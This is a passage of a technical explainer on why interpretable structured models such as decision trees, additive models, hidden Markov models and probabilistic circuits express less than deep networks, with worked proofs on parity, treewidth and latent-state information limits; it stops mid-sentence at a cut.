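# Why explainable structured models express less than deep networks and are hard to learn at scale

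## What structured models are and how their power is measured

A structured model is a machine-learning model whose form limits which variables may interact and how. The form can be a graph, a tree, a set of rules or a sum of separate terms, and a person or an exact algorithm can work with its parts. Deep networks, the models behind current chatbots and image generators, limit interactions far less and predict better on text and images. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether structured models can match them.

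### The main families

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will return within a month of discharge. A decision tree sends each patient's record down a series of yes-or-no tests (more than two admissions in the past year? over 75?) until the record reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list puts such tests in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits settles the matter: if more than two admissions, predict a return; otherwise, if over 80 and living alone, predict a return; otherwise predict none. An additive model has no branches. It sums one learned curve per input, for example

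$$s = f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{admissions}) + f_3(\text{blood pressure}),$$

and converts the total into a probability. A doctor can plot $f_1$ and see how much an extra year of age adds. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. As a rule of thumb, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend trees and rule lists for tables of categories with complex interactions, and additive models for continuous measurements that interact at most in pairs.

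Trees, rule lists and additive models usually predict one chosen output. A graphical model represents the probability distribution of all the variables together, using a graph whose edges show which variables depend directly on each other. In a Bayesian network, the edges are arrows. For example, a network describing a clinic's patients could have one arrow from flu to fever and another from flu to cough. In this clinic, 20% of patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it, while cough occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it. No arrow joins fever and cough, so once a doctor knows whether a patient has flu, knowing whether the patient has a fever doesn't help predict whether they have a cough.

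A hidden Markov model (HMM) applies the same idea to sequences. Each position $t$ has an observed token $x_t$, such as a word or part of a word, and a hidden variable $z_t$. The possible values of the hidden variable are its latent states, which the model infers and the data do not show. The probability of a sequence together with its hidden states is a product: the chance of the first state, the chance of each later state given the one before it, and the chance of each token given the state at its position. For three tokens that is

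$$\underbrace{p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)}_{\text{states}} \times \underbrace{p(x_1 \mid z_1)\,p(x_2 \mid z_2)\,p(x_3 \mid z_3)}_{\text{tokens}}.$$

A toy model of English might have two latent states, one producing mostly nouns and the other mostly verbs, and a small table of how often each state follows the other. A model with $h$ latent states and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens needs $h^2$ transition probabilities, $hV$ token probabilities and $h$ starting probabilities (*TRACE Back from the Future*, 2025). *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) points out that anything the earlier words imply about the later ones has to pass through the current latent state.

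Probabilistic circuits are the least familiar family, though Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, traces the idea back through older names such as arithmetic circuits and sum-product networks. A circuit is a graph of three types of node. Input nodes hold simple distributions, usually over one variable; product nodes multiply the values that reach them; sum nodes take weighted averages. The clinic makes a small circuit if flu is the hidden choice at a single sum node:

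$$p(\text{fever}, \text{cough}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.16.$$

Each product treats fever and cough as independent, but the mixture does not. Fever has probability 0.26 and cough 0.32, so if they were independent they would occur together only 8% of the time. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) describe sum nodes in general as making variables dependent through a shared hidden choice, with more latent states allowing stronger dependence. The latent states in the clinic example have names, while those in a circuit trained on photographs are only numbered.

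Two restrictions make exact answers fast to compute. Decomposability requires that the factors multiplied at a product node share no variables, and smoothness requires that all inputs to a sum node cover the same variables. Replacing every cough input with 1 and evaluating the circuit again gives the probability of fever, with or without a cough, as $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. This works for circuits of any size because a sum over a variable's values can be moved inside a weighted average, and at a product node it applies only to the factor that contains the variable. Peharz shows that computing such a marginal probability takes time linear in the number of edges. A conditional probability is then a ratio, here $0.16 / 0.26 \approx 0.62$ for cough given fever. The model families overlap. For example, *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,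 2026) treats the HMM as a particular circuit.

A deep network stacks layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and applies a nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts all the weights together. Training also produces the intermediate features, which nobody specifies, and a given unit need not stand for anything a person could name. In a Transformer, the design behind large language models, the network recomputes for each text how strongly each position influences the others, whereas a circuit's pattern of interaction is fixed. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024) add in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* that a circuit transforms probabilities and its weights keep a probabilistic meaning, while a network transforms the data itself.

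The looser form limits what a network can infer. A network trained to predict readmission estimates only the probability of that outcome given the record. Peharz notes that it offers no sound way to infer a missing part of the record from the rest.

### Readable and tractable

"Explainable" here means that a person can follow the model's parts from input to output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call that structural property interpretability and use "explainability" for the ability to map a model onto existing scientific knowledge. Other writers use the word for explanations of a black box produced after training. These are approximations, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, warn that they may misstate how the model reached its decision.

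Readability itself comes in more than one form. Billa and colleagues class decision trees as simulatable, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation by hand. They class additive models as decomposable: each part has a meaning of its own. (The circuit rule called decomposability is unrelated.)

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test of whether a model is fully interpretable to a particular person. One can run the model on an input and translate its output into human terms, or translate the input into human terms and let the person work out the answer. The model is fully interpretable to that person if both methods give the same answer for every input. Checking every input is impractical even for a tiny image, because 100 black-or-white pixels have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible settings. A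 person therefore needs a much smaller set of meaningful parts to reason with, and different sets may work for different people.

Sidheekh and Natarajan call a probability model tractable for a type of question if it yields the exact answer in time polynomial in the size of the model and the input. This definition does not require that people can understand the model. Smooth and decomposable circuits are tractable for marginal and conditional probabilities, but these two properties do not guarantee a fast way to find the single most probable setting of the variables. From here on, "tractable" means tractable for marginal and conditional probabilities.

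A structured model can be readable without allowing fast exact inference, or the reverse. A Bayesian network with a hundred named variables may be readable arrow by arrow, while exact inference takes time exponential in its treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained an HMM with 524,288 latent states per position on Text8, a collection of English text reduced to 26 letters and a space. An ordinary transition table of that size would require about 275 billion operations per character. They replaced it with a product of sparse matrices that, by their formula, requires about 760 million. Counted separately at each position in the data's 256-character passages, the model has about 134 million latent states. It still gives exact marginal probabilities, and every number in it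 has a precise meaning as a probability, but it is far too large for anyone to read.

### Expressive power and expressive efficiency

The expressive power of a model class is the set of functions or distributions that it can represent at any size. Many structured models are fully general by this measure. A decision tree over $n$ yes-or-no inputs can represent any function of them by testing every input on each branch and giving each of the $2^n$ combinations its own leaf. Peharz notes that circuits can approximate any probability density. The plain additive model is an exception. Without pair terms, it cannot represent an output that is on when exactly one of two switches is on.

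Power in this sense is easy to achieve. A look-up table, the extreme case given by Gambhir and colleagues, can reproduce any training data perfectly but predicts nothing about unseen cases. In practice, expressive efficiency separates the model classes. It measures how large a model of a given class must be to represent a given function.

A decision tree that determines whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs $2^{20}$ leaves, just over a million. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so every branch must test all 20. A network can do this with 20 hidden units. Unit $k$ turns on when at least $k$ switches are on, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones.

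Small changes to the rules of a model class can create gaps just as large. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, compared decomposable circuits with circuits that are also deterministic, which means that for any data point at most one input to each sum node is nonzero. Determinism makes the most probable setting of the variables easy to find. Their test case is an $n \times n$ grid of bits, which is accepted if either the number of rows or the number of columns whose count of ones is divisible by three is odd. A decomposable circuit of size on the order of $n^2$ can represent a distribution over the accepted grids, but any circuit that is also deterministic needs a size exponential in $n$ to do so.

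The model must still be exponentially large even if the probability it assigns to any event may differ from the target distribution's by up to almost 1/16.

So the dispute over structured models is mostly about size, which affects not only memory but also how much training data a model needs and whether a person can follow it. A tree with a million leaves needs enough training examples to set every leaf and, unlike a tree with ten, is too large for a person to follow.

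### How researchers score the models

For models that predict one output, the usual score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. For probability models it is the negative log-likelihood, the average penalty for the probability a model gave to what occurred:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i).$$

A lower negative log-likelihood is better. It is zero for an outcome that the model gave probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits.

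Language results often appear as perplexity, the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token. It reads as the number of equally likely choices that would leave the same uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues report a perplexity of 190.34 for their HMM on the One Billion Word dataset. Taking the logarithm to base 2,

$$\log_2 190.34 \approx 7.57 \text{ bits per token}.$$

Assigning equal probability to all 8,192 tokens in that vocabulary would give a loss of 13 bits per token. Each one-bit reduction in loss halves the perplexity, so a difference that looks large in perplexity can be only a couple of bits. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split the text into the same tokens.

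For images, the usual measure is bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits per data value, such as one color value of a pixel. A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 such values, each of which takes 8 bits to store uncompressed. The best circuit that Zhang and colleagues built scored 4.62 on images of this size, or about 14,200 bits per image, compared with 24,576 uncompressed. How the data is prepared can change the score more than a better model would. The same design scored 4.01 after a color conversion that discards some detail, so that score can't be compared with the score of a network tested on the full colors.

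### Why the shortfall matters, and five views of it

People concerned with AI safety want models that are readable and also learn at large scale. Behavioral tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, and a model can give right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere. Rudin and colleagues call this the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. If the model is readable, an inspector has a chance of finding the bad reason before anyone relies on the answers. Rudin and colleagues add that readability lets people decide whether to trust a model, and that they may decide not to. But a readable model of hospital readmissions is little help with a system that writes software or converses with millions of people. A structured model would have to learn from text and images about as well as networks do to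 replace such a system, or to supply the world model (a learned model of how an environment will change) that some safety proposals would use to check the system's plans.

There are five views of the shortfall. The first is that the form of structured models excludes too much. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trace the gap between circuits and Transformers to the way circuits form their predictions and to their fixed pattern of interactions. The second is that learning fails to use the capacity these models already have. Shao and Liu raise this possibility after finding that trained circuits capture much less dependence between variables than their latent states allow. Third, Rudin and colleagues hold that nothing is lost on much real data, because a readable model can match the black box. The fourth view is more pessimistic: a structured model large enough to rival a deep network would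 have too many parts for anyone to read, which would defeat its purpose. The fifth is to keep the network and build readable parts into it, such as a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the prediction must pass.

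## The view that trees, rules and additive models exclude too much

On this view, a type of model simple enough for a person to follow cannot represent some functions, or can represent them only at an impractical size, and more training data does not change this. Gambhir and colleagues treat this as a basic limitation of interpretable models, whose simple structure restricts them to simple patterns. A few lines of arithmetic prove that additive models cannot represent some functions at any size.

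### What an additive model cannot represent

Two switches, one at each end of a staircase, control a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. If each switch is 0 or 1, an additive model of the lamp would have to satisfy four equations:

$$f_1(0)+f_2(0)=0, \qquad f_1(1)+f_2(1)=0,$$
$$f_1(0)+f_2(1)=1, \qquad f_1(1)+f_2(0)=1.$$

Adding the two equations in the top row gives $f_1(0)+f_1(1)+f_2(0)+f_2(1)=0$. Adding the two in the bottom row gives the same sum on the left but 2 on the right, so no pair of curves can satisfy all four equations.

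An additive model fails even if it only has to score above some cut-off $t$ when the lamp is on, and at or below $t$ when it is off. The two "on" scores would have to total more than $2t$ and the two "off" scores at most $2t$, but an additive model makes the two totals equal. If all four settings are equally common, the best-fitting curves are flat, because the lamp is on half the time for each position of either switch. Someone who plotted those curves would wrongly conclude that neither switch matters.

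One extra term, $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$, repairs the model, since a table of four numbers can hold the right answer for each setting. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that most real functions of several variables need such interaction terms, and that their number explodes. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, tiny by current standards, has 3,072 inputs. The possible pairs and triples number

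$$\frac{3072 \times 3071}{2} = 4{,}717{,}056 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3072 \times 3071 \times 3070}{6} \approx 4.8 \text{ billion}.$$

There are about 3.7 trillion sets of four inputs. If each pair term were a table with one entry for every combination of the two inputs' 256 levels, the pair terms alone would need about 309 billion entries.

An additive model limited to pair terms, or to terms of any fixed order, cannot represent every function. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of $n$ switches are on. If each term in a model involves at most $n-1$ of the switches, the model's predictions sum to zero over all $2^n$ settings when those with an even number of switches on are added and those with an odd number are subtracted. This is because each term leaves out at least one switch, and flipping that switch reverses the sign without changing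 the term. The same signed sum for parity is $-2^{n-1}$, so no such model can represent it. Pair terms therefore cannot represent the parity of three switches, triples cannot represent that of four, and so on.

Lower-order terms don't provide even a partial fit. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) notes that parity is uncorrelated with every smaller subset of its inputs when all settings are equally likely. A model with pair terms would therefore do no better on three switches than one that always predicted 50%.

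### Parity in trees and rules

An exact decision tree for the parity of $n$ switches needs $2^n$ leaves, so 20 switches need about a million. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* that a much smaller tree cannot be right nearly all the time. A leaf reached without testing every switch covers equally many odd and even settings, so its prediction is wrong on half of them. A tree with $L$ leaves is therefore right on at most $(2^n+L)/2$ of the $2^n$ settings. With 1,000 leaves and 20 switches, that is 50.05% of the settings.

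Rules do little better. Suppose each rule joins conditions with "and" (switch 1 on, switch 2 off, switch 5 on), and the output is 1 if any rule fits. Xu (2021) proves in *Separating Circuits* that parity then needs at least $2^{n-1}$ rules. If a rule left out a switch, flipping that switch would keep the output at 1 when the correct answer had changed to 0. Every rule must therefore mention all $n$ switches, so it fits only one setting. Half of the $2^n$ settings are odd, and each needs its own rule. For 20 switches, that makes 524,288 rules of 20 conditions each.

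A network can tell whether an odd number of 20 switches are on with only 20 hidden threshold units, where unit $k$ turns on when at least $k$ switches are on. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives this construction. With seven switches on, units 1 to 7 are on, and the output layer computes $1-1+1-1+1-1+1=1$. With eight on, it computes 0. The network has 400 input weights, 20 thresholds, 20 output weights and one final cut-off, or 441 numbers in total. Paturi and Saks showed that a two-layer network of majority units needs at least on the order of $n/\log^2 n$ units for $n$ switches, a bound cited in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015), so this design is not far from the minimum.

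Ordinary "and" and "or" gates can achieve the saving without threshold units if there are enough layers. Xu describes a circuit that takes the exclusive-or of the switches in pairs, then of the results in pairs, until one answer remains. For 20 switches, that takes 19 exclusive-ors of three gates each, or 57 gates, not counting negations. With any fixed number of layers $d$, however, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}/10}$ once $n$ is large. The rule set above has only two layers and can't compute an intermediate result once and reuse it.

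A tree has the same problem. After ten switches it has split into 1,024 subtrees, though it needs only two different ones, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". If the tree could merge identical subtrees, 39 tests would be enough. A person can easily follow that procedure by going along the row of switches and tracking whether the count is odd. Parity is therefore an argument against flat trees and flat rule sets, but not against readable models in general.

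### Slanted boundaries and raw pixels

Trees also struggle with functions much more ordinary than parity. Suppose a condition depends on whether a patient weighs more now than at the last visit. On a plot of the two weights, the boundary between yes and no is a diagonal line. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with one cut-off, so it can only split the plot vertically or horizontally, and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

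The number of leaves a tree needs can be calculated if both weights are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the patients are spread evenly over the square. Suppose the tree divides one axis into $k$ equal strips and gives each strip its own cut-off at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The small triangles between the cut-offs and the diagonal are misclassified, and together they cover $1/(4k)$ of the square. An error of 1% therefore requires 25 strips, or 50 leaves. If the boundary slants across three inputs instead of two, dividing the axes just as finely requires 625 columns, and across ten inputs it requires about 3.8 trillion.

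An additive model represents the two-weight boundary exactly, with $f_1$ as the current weight, $f_2$ as minus the previous weight, and a cut-off of zero. Trees and additive models therefore have different limitations. A tree is compact when a few inputs interact sharply, and an additive model is compact when many inputs each have a small effect on the answer.

An analyst who notices the problem can add a column for the change in weight, after which one test is enough. This often works for tables because each column already means something, unlike a single pixel. Seet and colleagues point out that a table's columns can be reordered without losing information, while the arrangement of pixels carries much of what an image shows. They think trees have not overtaken networks on images and language, where the inputs are poorly defined, because each test in a tree uses only one input.

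The test "is the red value at row 12, column 17 above 140?" is easy to follow but almost useless for recognizing a bird, because if the bird moves one pixel to the left, that position shows a different part of it. A beak that fits in a 5-by-5-pixel patch can sit in 784 places in a 32-by-32 image, and a flat set of rules needs a separate version of the beak test for each place. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before Transformers, applies the same small set of weights at every position.

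### Repairs and their cost in readability

Adding terms for pairs of features is the mildest way to make an additive model more expressive. A person can view each term as a heat map. A table with 23 columns has only 253 pairs, but a collection of newsgroup posts described by 146,016 word features has 10.7 billion. Some methods therefore use a statistical test to select a small number of pairs, which requires repeated retraining.

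In 2022 Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, found a way to include all the pairs without giving each its own parameter. They replaced the full grid of pair weights with a sum of $r$ squares:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j \;=\; \sum_{m=1}^{r} \lambda_m\,(u_m \cdot x)^2.$$

Each vector $u_m$ holds one weight per input. The model takes the weighted sum of the inputs, squares it and multiplies the result by the number $\lambda_m$. Exclusive-or needs only one square, because $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Replacing the squares with cubes gives interactions among three inputs, and higher powers give higher-order interactions. With 3,072 inputs and $r=100$ vectors, each order takes about 307,000 parameters, compared with 4.7 million separate weights for pairs or 4.8 billion for triples.

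The formula saves parameters only if a small $r$ is enough. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the necessary $r$ grows polynomially with the number of inputs, though they expect correlations in real data to keep it low. Having fewer parameters also doesn't make the model easier to read. A reader can recover the weight of any pair as $w_{ij}=\sum_m \lambda_m u_{mi}u_{mj}$, but squaring a single sum over 3,072 inputs creates millions of such weights. For a bird-recognition task with 278 named attributes, Dubey and colleagues added a penalty that pushed most pair weights to zero. About 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy, but that is still some 2,300 pairs.

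A convolutional network first converted each photograph into named features, such as the shape of the beak, and the polynomial model predicted the species from those. The polynomial model never used the pixels directly, so the results on photographs are little evidence of whether an additive form could cope with them.

Dubey and colleagues also tested readability on people. Participants saw an explanation of a prediction, without the photograph, and had to guess which of two bird classes the model had chosen. With seven-term explanations, they were right 71% of the time for the pair model and 67% for a linear model. They were right 65% of the time for a deep network explained by LIME, a method that fits a simple approximation around one prediction. Guessing would give 50%, and these averages exclude participants who got their first answer wrong. So pair terms did not make the explanations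 harder to use, and may have helped. But accuracy was highest at seven terms and fell with longer explanations, and seven terms is very few for a model with thousands of active pairs.

Tree ensembles are a more popular repair. In boosting, each new small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. A random forest trains many trees on different samples of the data and takes their average or majority vote. Seet and colleagues describe both as giving up readability for much better performance. Neither removes the limits on parity. A tree that makes six tests on the way to a leaf can combine at most six inputs, so a sum of such trees is an additive model with terms of at most order six. By the cancellation argument above, no number of these trees can represent the parity of seven switches, even with a cut-off applied to the sum. Lyu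 and colleagues proved a related bound, that a voting forest whose trees each make at most $2n$ tests needs at least $2^n$ parameters in total.

Stacking trees works far better than adding them up. In a deep forest, each layer of trees receives the original inputs and the previous layer's outputs. Lyu and colleagues analyzed a simplified version with one small tree per layer. For parity, each tree updates the previous output using one more switch, so the chain merges branches that a single tree has to repeat. The chain needs at most $20n$ parameters for $n$ switches, or 400 for 20 switches. A single tree needs at least 524,288 for 20 switches, even if it may be wrong a quarter of the time. Stacking also carries little risk, because for any function a chain needs at most $4n+1$ times as many parameters as the best single tree.

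They also trained such models on a version of parity with eight inputs of four values each. A chain of four trees reached 99% accuracy with 63 leaves in total, while a forest of 19 trees needed 51,972 leaves. They had to skew the input distribution to get this result. When all inputs are equally likely, no first test improves the prediction, so the usual training method, which picks the test that looks best at each step, has no basis for choosing one.

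*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to compare how hard it is for a computer to explain the predictions of a single tree and of an ensemble. For example, a doctor might want to know whether "over 75, with three admissions" is enough to settle a patient's prediction, whatever the rest of the record contains. For one tree, a program can check whether every leaf that such a patient could reach gives the same prediction. For an ensemble, it has to consider combinations of leaves, and 100 trees with eight leaves each have up to $8^{100}$ combinations. The paper shows that this problem is coNP-complete for ensembles, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Finding the smallest change to a record that would reverse the prediction is easy for one tree but NP-complete for an ensemble. Limiting the ensemble to a few trees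 makes these problems easier, but limiting each tree to a constant size doesn't.

A single tree can also be hard to explain, since finding the smallest set of facts that settles its prediction is NP-complete. Yet Seet and colleagues note that even for ensembles such as boosted trees and forests, an algorithm called TreeSHAP efficiently computes an exact credit score for each input. These scores divide up the ensemble's summed output, so the algorithm can work tree by tree and add the results. The final yes-or-no vote can't be split up this way, and Bassan and colleagues proved that computing the same kind of credit for the vote is #P-hard, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

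Chains of trees have a different drawback. In the parity example, each tree passes the next a message with an obvious meaning, "odd so far". In a chain trained on medical records, the trees pass along provisional predictions, and there may be no phrase that describes what each tree adds.

First-order rules are still rules, but they can contain variables that range over objects. "Some bright pixel has a bright pixel immediately to its right" is one first-order rule. A flat rule set for a 32-by-32 image needs 992 rules to express it, one for each neighboring pair in a row. If rules can also refer to their own conclusions, parity has a short definition for any number of switches: the count is odd after switch $i$ if switch $i$ is on and the count was even before it, or if switch $i$ is off and the count was odd before it. Two similar rules cover the even case.

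This is probably the most readable of the repairs, but someone has to supply the vocabulary. "Bright" and "to its right" are easy to define for pixels, but "beak" isn't, and if a system relies on a network to recognize beaks, that part of it is still unreadable. The variables also increase the number of possible rules that a learning program has to search.

### Whether parity is a fair test

Nearly every function is too complex for networks of practical size too. Xu restates Claude Shannon's 1949 theorem that almost all yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits need circuits of about $2^n/n$ gates. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* gives a similar lower bound, on the order of $2^n/n^2$, for two-layer threshold networks. The first view of the shortfall therefore depends on there being functions that trees handle badly, that networks represent compactly and learn from data, and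 that matter in practice.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that networks of linear size can express parity, but gradient descent, the usual way of training them, cannot learn it in polynomially many steps when the relevant subset of switches is unknown. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using averages over many examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why these averages give so little information about parity. With $d$ switches there are $2^d$ possible subsets, and one average measured to within a tolerance $\tau$ can test only about $1/\tau^2$ of them. At a tolerance of 0.01 that is 10,000 subsets, while 100 switches have about $10^{30}$. The data still contain the information needed to find the subset, because without noise each example gives a linear equation about which switches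 belong to it, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

Learning parity over a small subset of switches is feasible but takes many queries. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a method that relies on averages needs on the order of $d^k$ queries to learn the parity of $k$ switches out of $d$, so finding three relevant switches among 100 takes about a million. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, caution that these bounds are only a heuristic for gradient descent on small random batches. They mention a network that learns parity this way, but its architecture is extremely unnatural and makes training simulate the elimination procedure.

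If training cannot find the compact network, its existence does not explain why trained networks beat trees. Furman and colleagues call such worst cases clearly unrealistic, given how well deep learning works. They conclude that the target functions met in practice must have some property that parity lacks.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that the main property is composition. Any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time breaks down into polynomially many parts, each with only a few inputs, and a deep network can copy that arrangement. To approximate such a function of $d$ inputs to within $\varepsilon$, they cite a bound of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters for a network with one hidden layer and $d\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a deep one. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion parameters against 1,000. They say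 this concerns only representation, not learning. Parity is itself a composition of small parts, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples.

Some compositions are learnable, however, and one of them supports the first view better than parity does. Let $p_k$ be $+1$ if an even number of the first $k$ switches are on and $-1$ if an odd number are. The staircase function is

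$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

Each term of a staircase function builds on the one before, so training can progress from simple patterns to complicated ones. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent, applied layer by layer to specialized deep networks, learns these functions in polynomial time.

An exact decision tree for this function needs at least $2^n/n$ leaves, or about 52,000 for 20 switches. The product of the function and $p_n$ averages exactly 1 over all settings, and the contributions of the leaves must add up to that average. A leaf that doesn't test every switch contributes nothing, and a leaf that does contributes at most $n/2^n$.

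Approximation does help in this case. A tree that tests only the first ten switches has 1,024 leaves and accounts for half of the variance. An additive model accounts for 5%, and adding every pair term raises that to 10%. Restricting a model's form reduces its accuracy gradually, and the loss on practical problems depends on how much of their variation lies in high-order terms.

At least one ordinary table seems to contain many interactions between inputs. Dubey and colleagues predicted forest type from 54 terrain measurements in the forest-cover data. Their best model with pair terms reached 78% accuracy, against 97% for a deep network. Adding third-order terms raised it to 89%, and giving each input eight learned curves instead of one raised it to 94%. Eight curves per input without any interactions reached only 76%, so the interactions account for most of the gain. But Dubey and colleagues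 consider additive models no longer interpretable once a term combines more than two inputs.

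## The view that graphical models and circuits pay for exact inference

The cancellation argument against additive models does not apply to graphical models and probabilistic circuits, because they can represent interactions among any number of variables. A hidden Markov model can represent parity, which small trees cannot, with only two latent states, "odd so far" and "even so far". On this view, the requirement to compute exact answers efficiently limits these models. Only models of a restricted form can meet it, and under the restrictions some simple distributions need enormous models.

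### Tables and treewidth

A Bayesian network stores a table for each variable, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. A symptom with $k$ yes-or-no causes therefore needs $2^k$ rows, which is eight for three causes, about a million for 20 and more than a billion for 30. Sometimes a formula can replace the table. If each cause independently produces the symptom with its own probability, $k$ numbers are enough. The formula shortens only the model's description, though, and Peharz warns that graphical models can be easy to represent but "hard to run".

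Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain, and we want the probability of the last one alone. Summing over every setting of the other 99 would take $2^{99}$ terms. A faster method removes one variable at a time. To remove the first variable, we multiply the tables that mention it and sum over its two values, which leaves a table over the second variable. Removing the second leaves a table over the third, and so on. No table covers more than two variables, however long the chain is.

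On a square grid, where each variable interacts with its neighbors above, below, left and right, removing a variable creates new connections. Removing the top left corner puts its two neighbors into one table, and by the end of the first row the table is as wide as the grid. Treewidth measures this growth. For a given order of removal, count how many other variables share a table with each variable when its turn comes, and note the largest count. The treewidth is the smallest such number that any order can achieve. (In a Bayesian network, a child and all its parents count as connected from the start.)

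A chain has treewidth 1, and an $L \times L$ grid has treewidth $L$. With binary variables and treewidth $w$, the largest table has $2^{w+1}$ entries, which is 2,048 for a 10-by-10 grid, about 8.6 billion for 32 by 32, and $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for 100 by 100.

The same kind of sum also makes learning hard. Many graphical models define probabilities only up to a constant, and computing that constant requires summing over every setting of the variables. Poon and Domingos (2012), in *Sum-Product Networks*, called the constant the key limiting factor in both learning and inference. They looked for conditions that make it efficient to compute and proposed the sum-product network, an early form of probabilistic circuit.

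### How much a hidden variable can carry

An HMM keeps its treewidth low by letting the tokens interact only through a chain of hidden variables. This limits how strongly one part of a sequence can depend on another. Suppose two blocks of variables, $A$ and $B$, interact only through a hidden variable $Z$ with $h$ latent states, so that they are independent once $Z$ is known. Their mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ saves in describing $B$. Then

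$$I(A;B) \;\le\; I(A;B,Z) \;=\; I(A;Z) + \underbrace{I(A;B \mid Z)}_{0} \;\le\; H(Z) \;\le\; \log_2 h.$$

The first step holds because $B$ and $Z$ together provide at least as much information about $A$ as $B$ does alone. The term over the brace is zero because $Z$ accounts for all the dependence between $A$ and $B$. $H(Z)$ is the average number of bits needed to describe $Z$, and it reaches $\log_2 h$ only when all $h$ states are equally likely.

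In the clinic where 20% of patients have flu, $H(Z)$ is 0.72 bits. Fever and cough could share at most that much information, and they share about 0.1 bits.

A text that contains ten random tokens and later repeats them is much harder to model. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each random token carries $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits and the two passages share about 156 bits. An HMM needs at least $2^{156}$ latent states, or about $10^{47}$, to carry that information from one passage to the other. The HMM with 524,288 latent states described earlier can carry 19 bits, a little more than one random token. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so each token takes fewer bits, but each additional bit still doubles the number of states needed.

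The same limit applies to structured-decomposable circuits, a large class in which any two product nodes over the same variables split them in the same way. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a circuit is equivalent to a tree-shaped Bayesian network with one hidden variable at each split. With $n$ variables and at most $h$ product nodes per split, the circuit has on the order of $nh^2$ edges. The variables below any split share at most $\log_2 h$ bits with the rest. Raising that limit by one bit at every split doubles $h$, which can quadruple the number of edges.

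A circuit's size depends heavily on how it splits the tokens. If it pairs the first token with the eleventh, the second with the twelfth, and so on, each pair needs one sum node with 50,257 inputs, and the whole circuit needs about half a million products instead of $10^{47}$ states.

Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, analyzed the same task for strings of $n$ bits whose first half equals the second. A circuit with three layers needs at least $2^{n/2}$ nodes, while a circuit with four layers can pair each bit with its copy and needs only on the order of $n$. Even if a quarter of the three-layer circuit's probability falls on wrong strings, and the right ones are only roughly equally likely, it still needs at least $2^{n/2-2}/3$ nodes, or about 87,000 for 40 bits. But whoever builds the circuit must know in advance where the repeat will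 come, and in ordinary text it can come anywhere.

### Why smoothness and decomposability make marginals cheap

To find a marginal probability, one adds up the circuit's output over the unwanted variables. At a sum node, as in the clinic example, this addition moves inside the weighted average. At a product node whose factors share no variables, it splits into separate additions:

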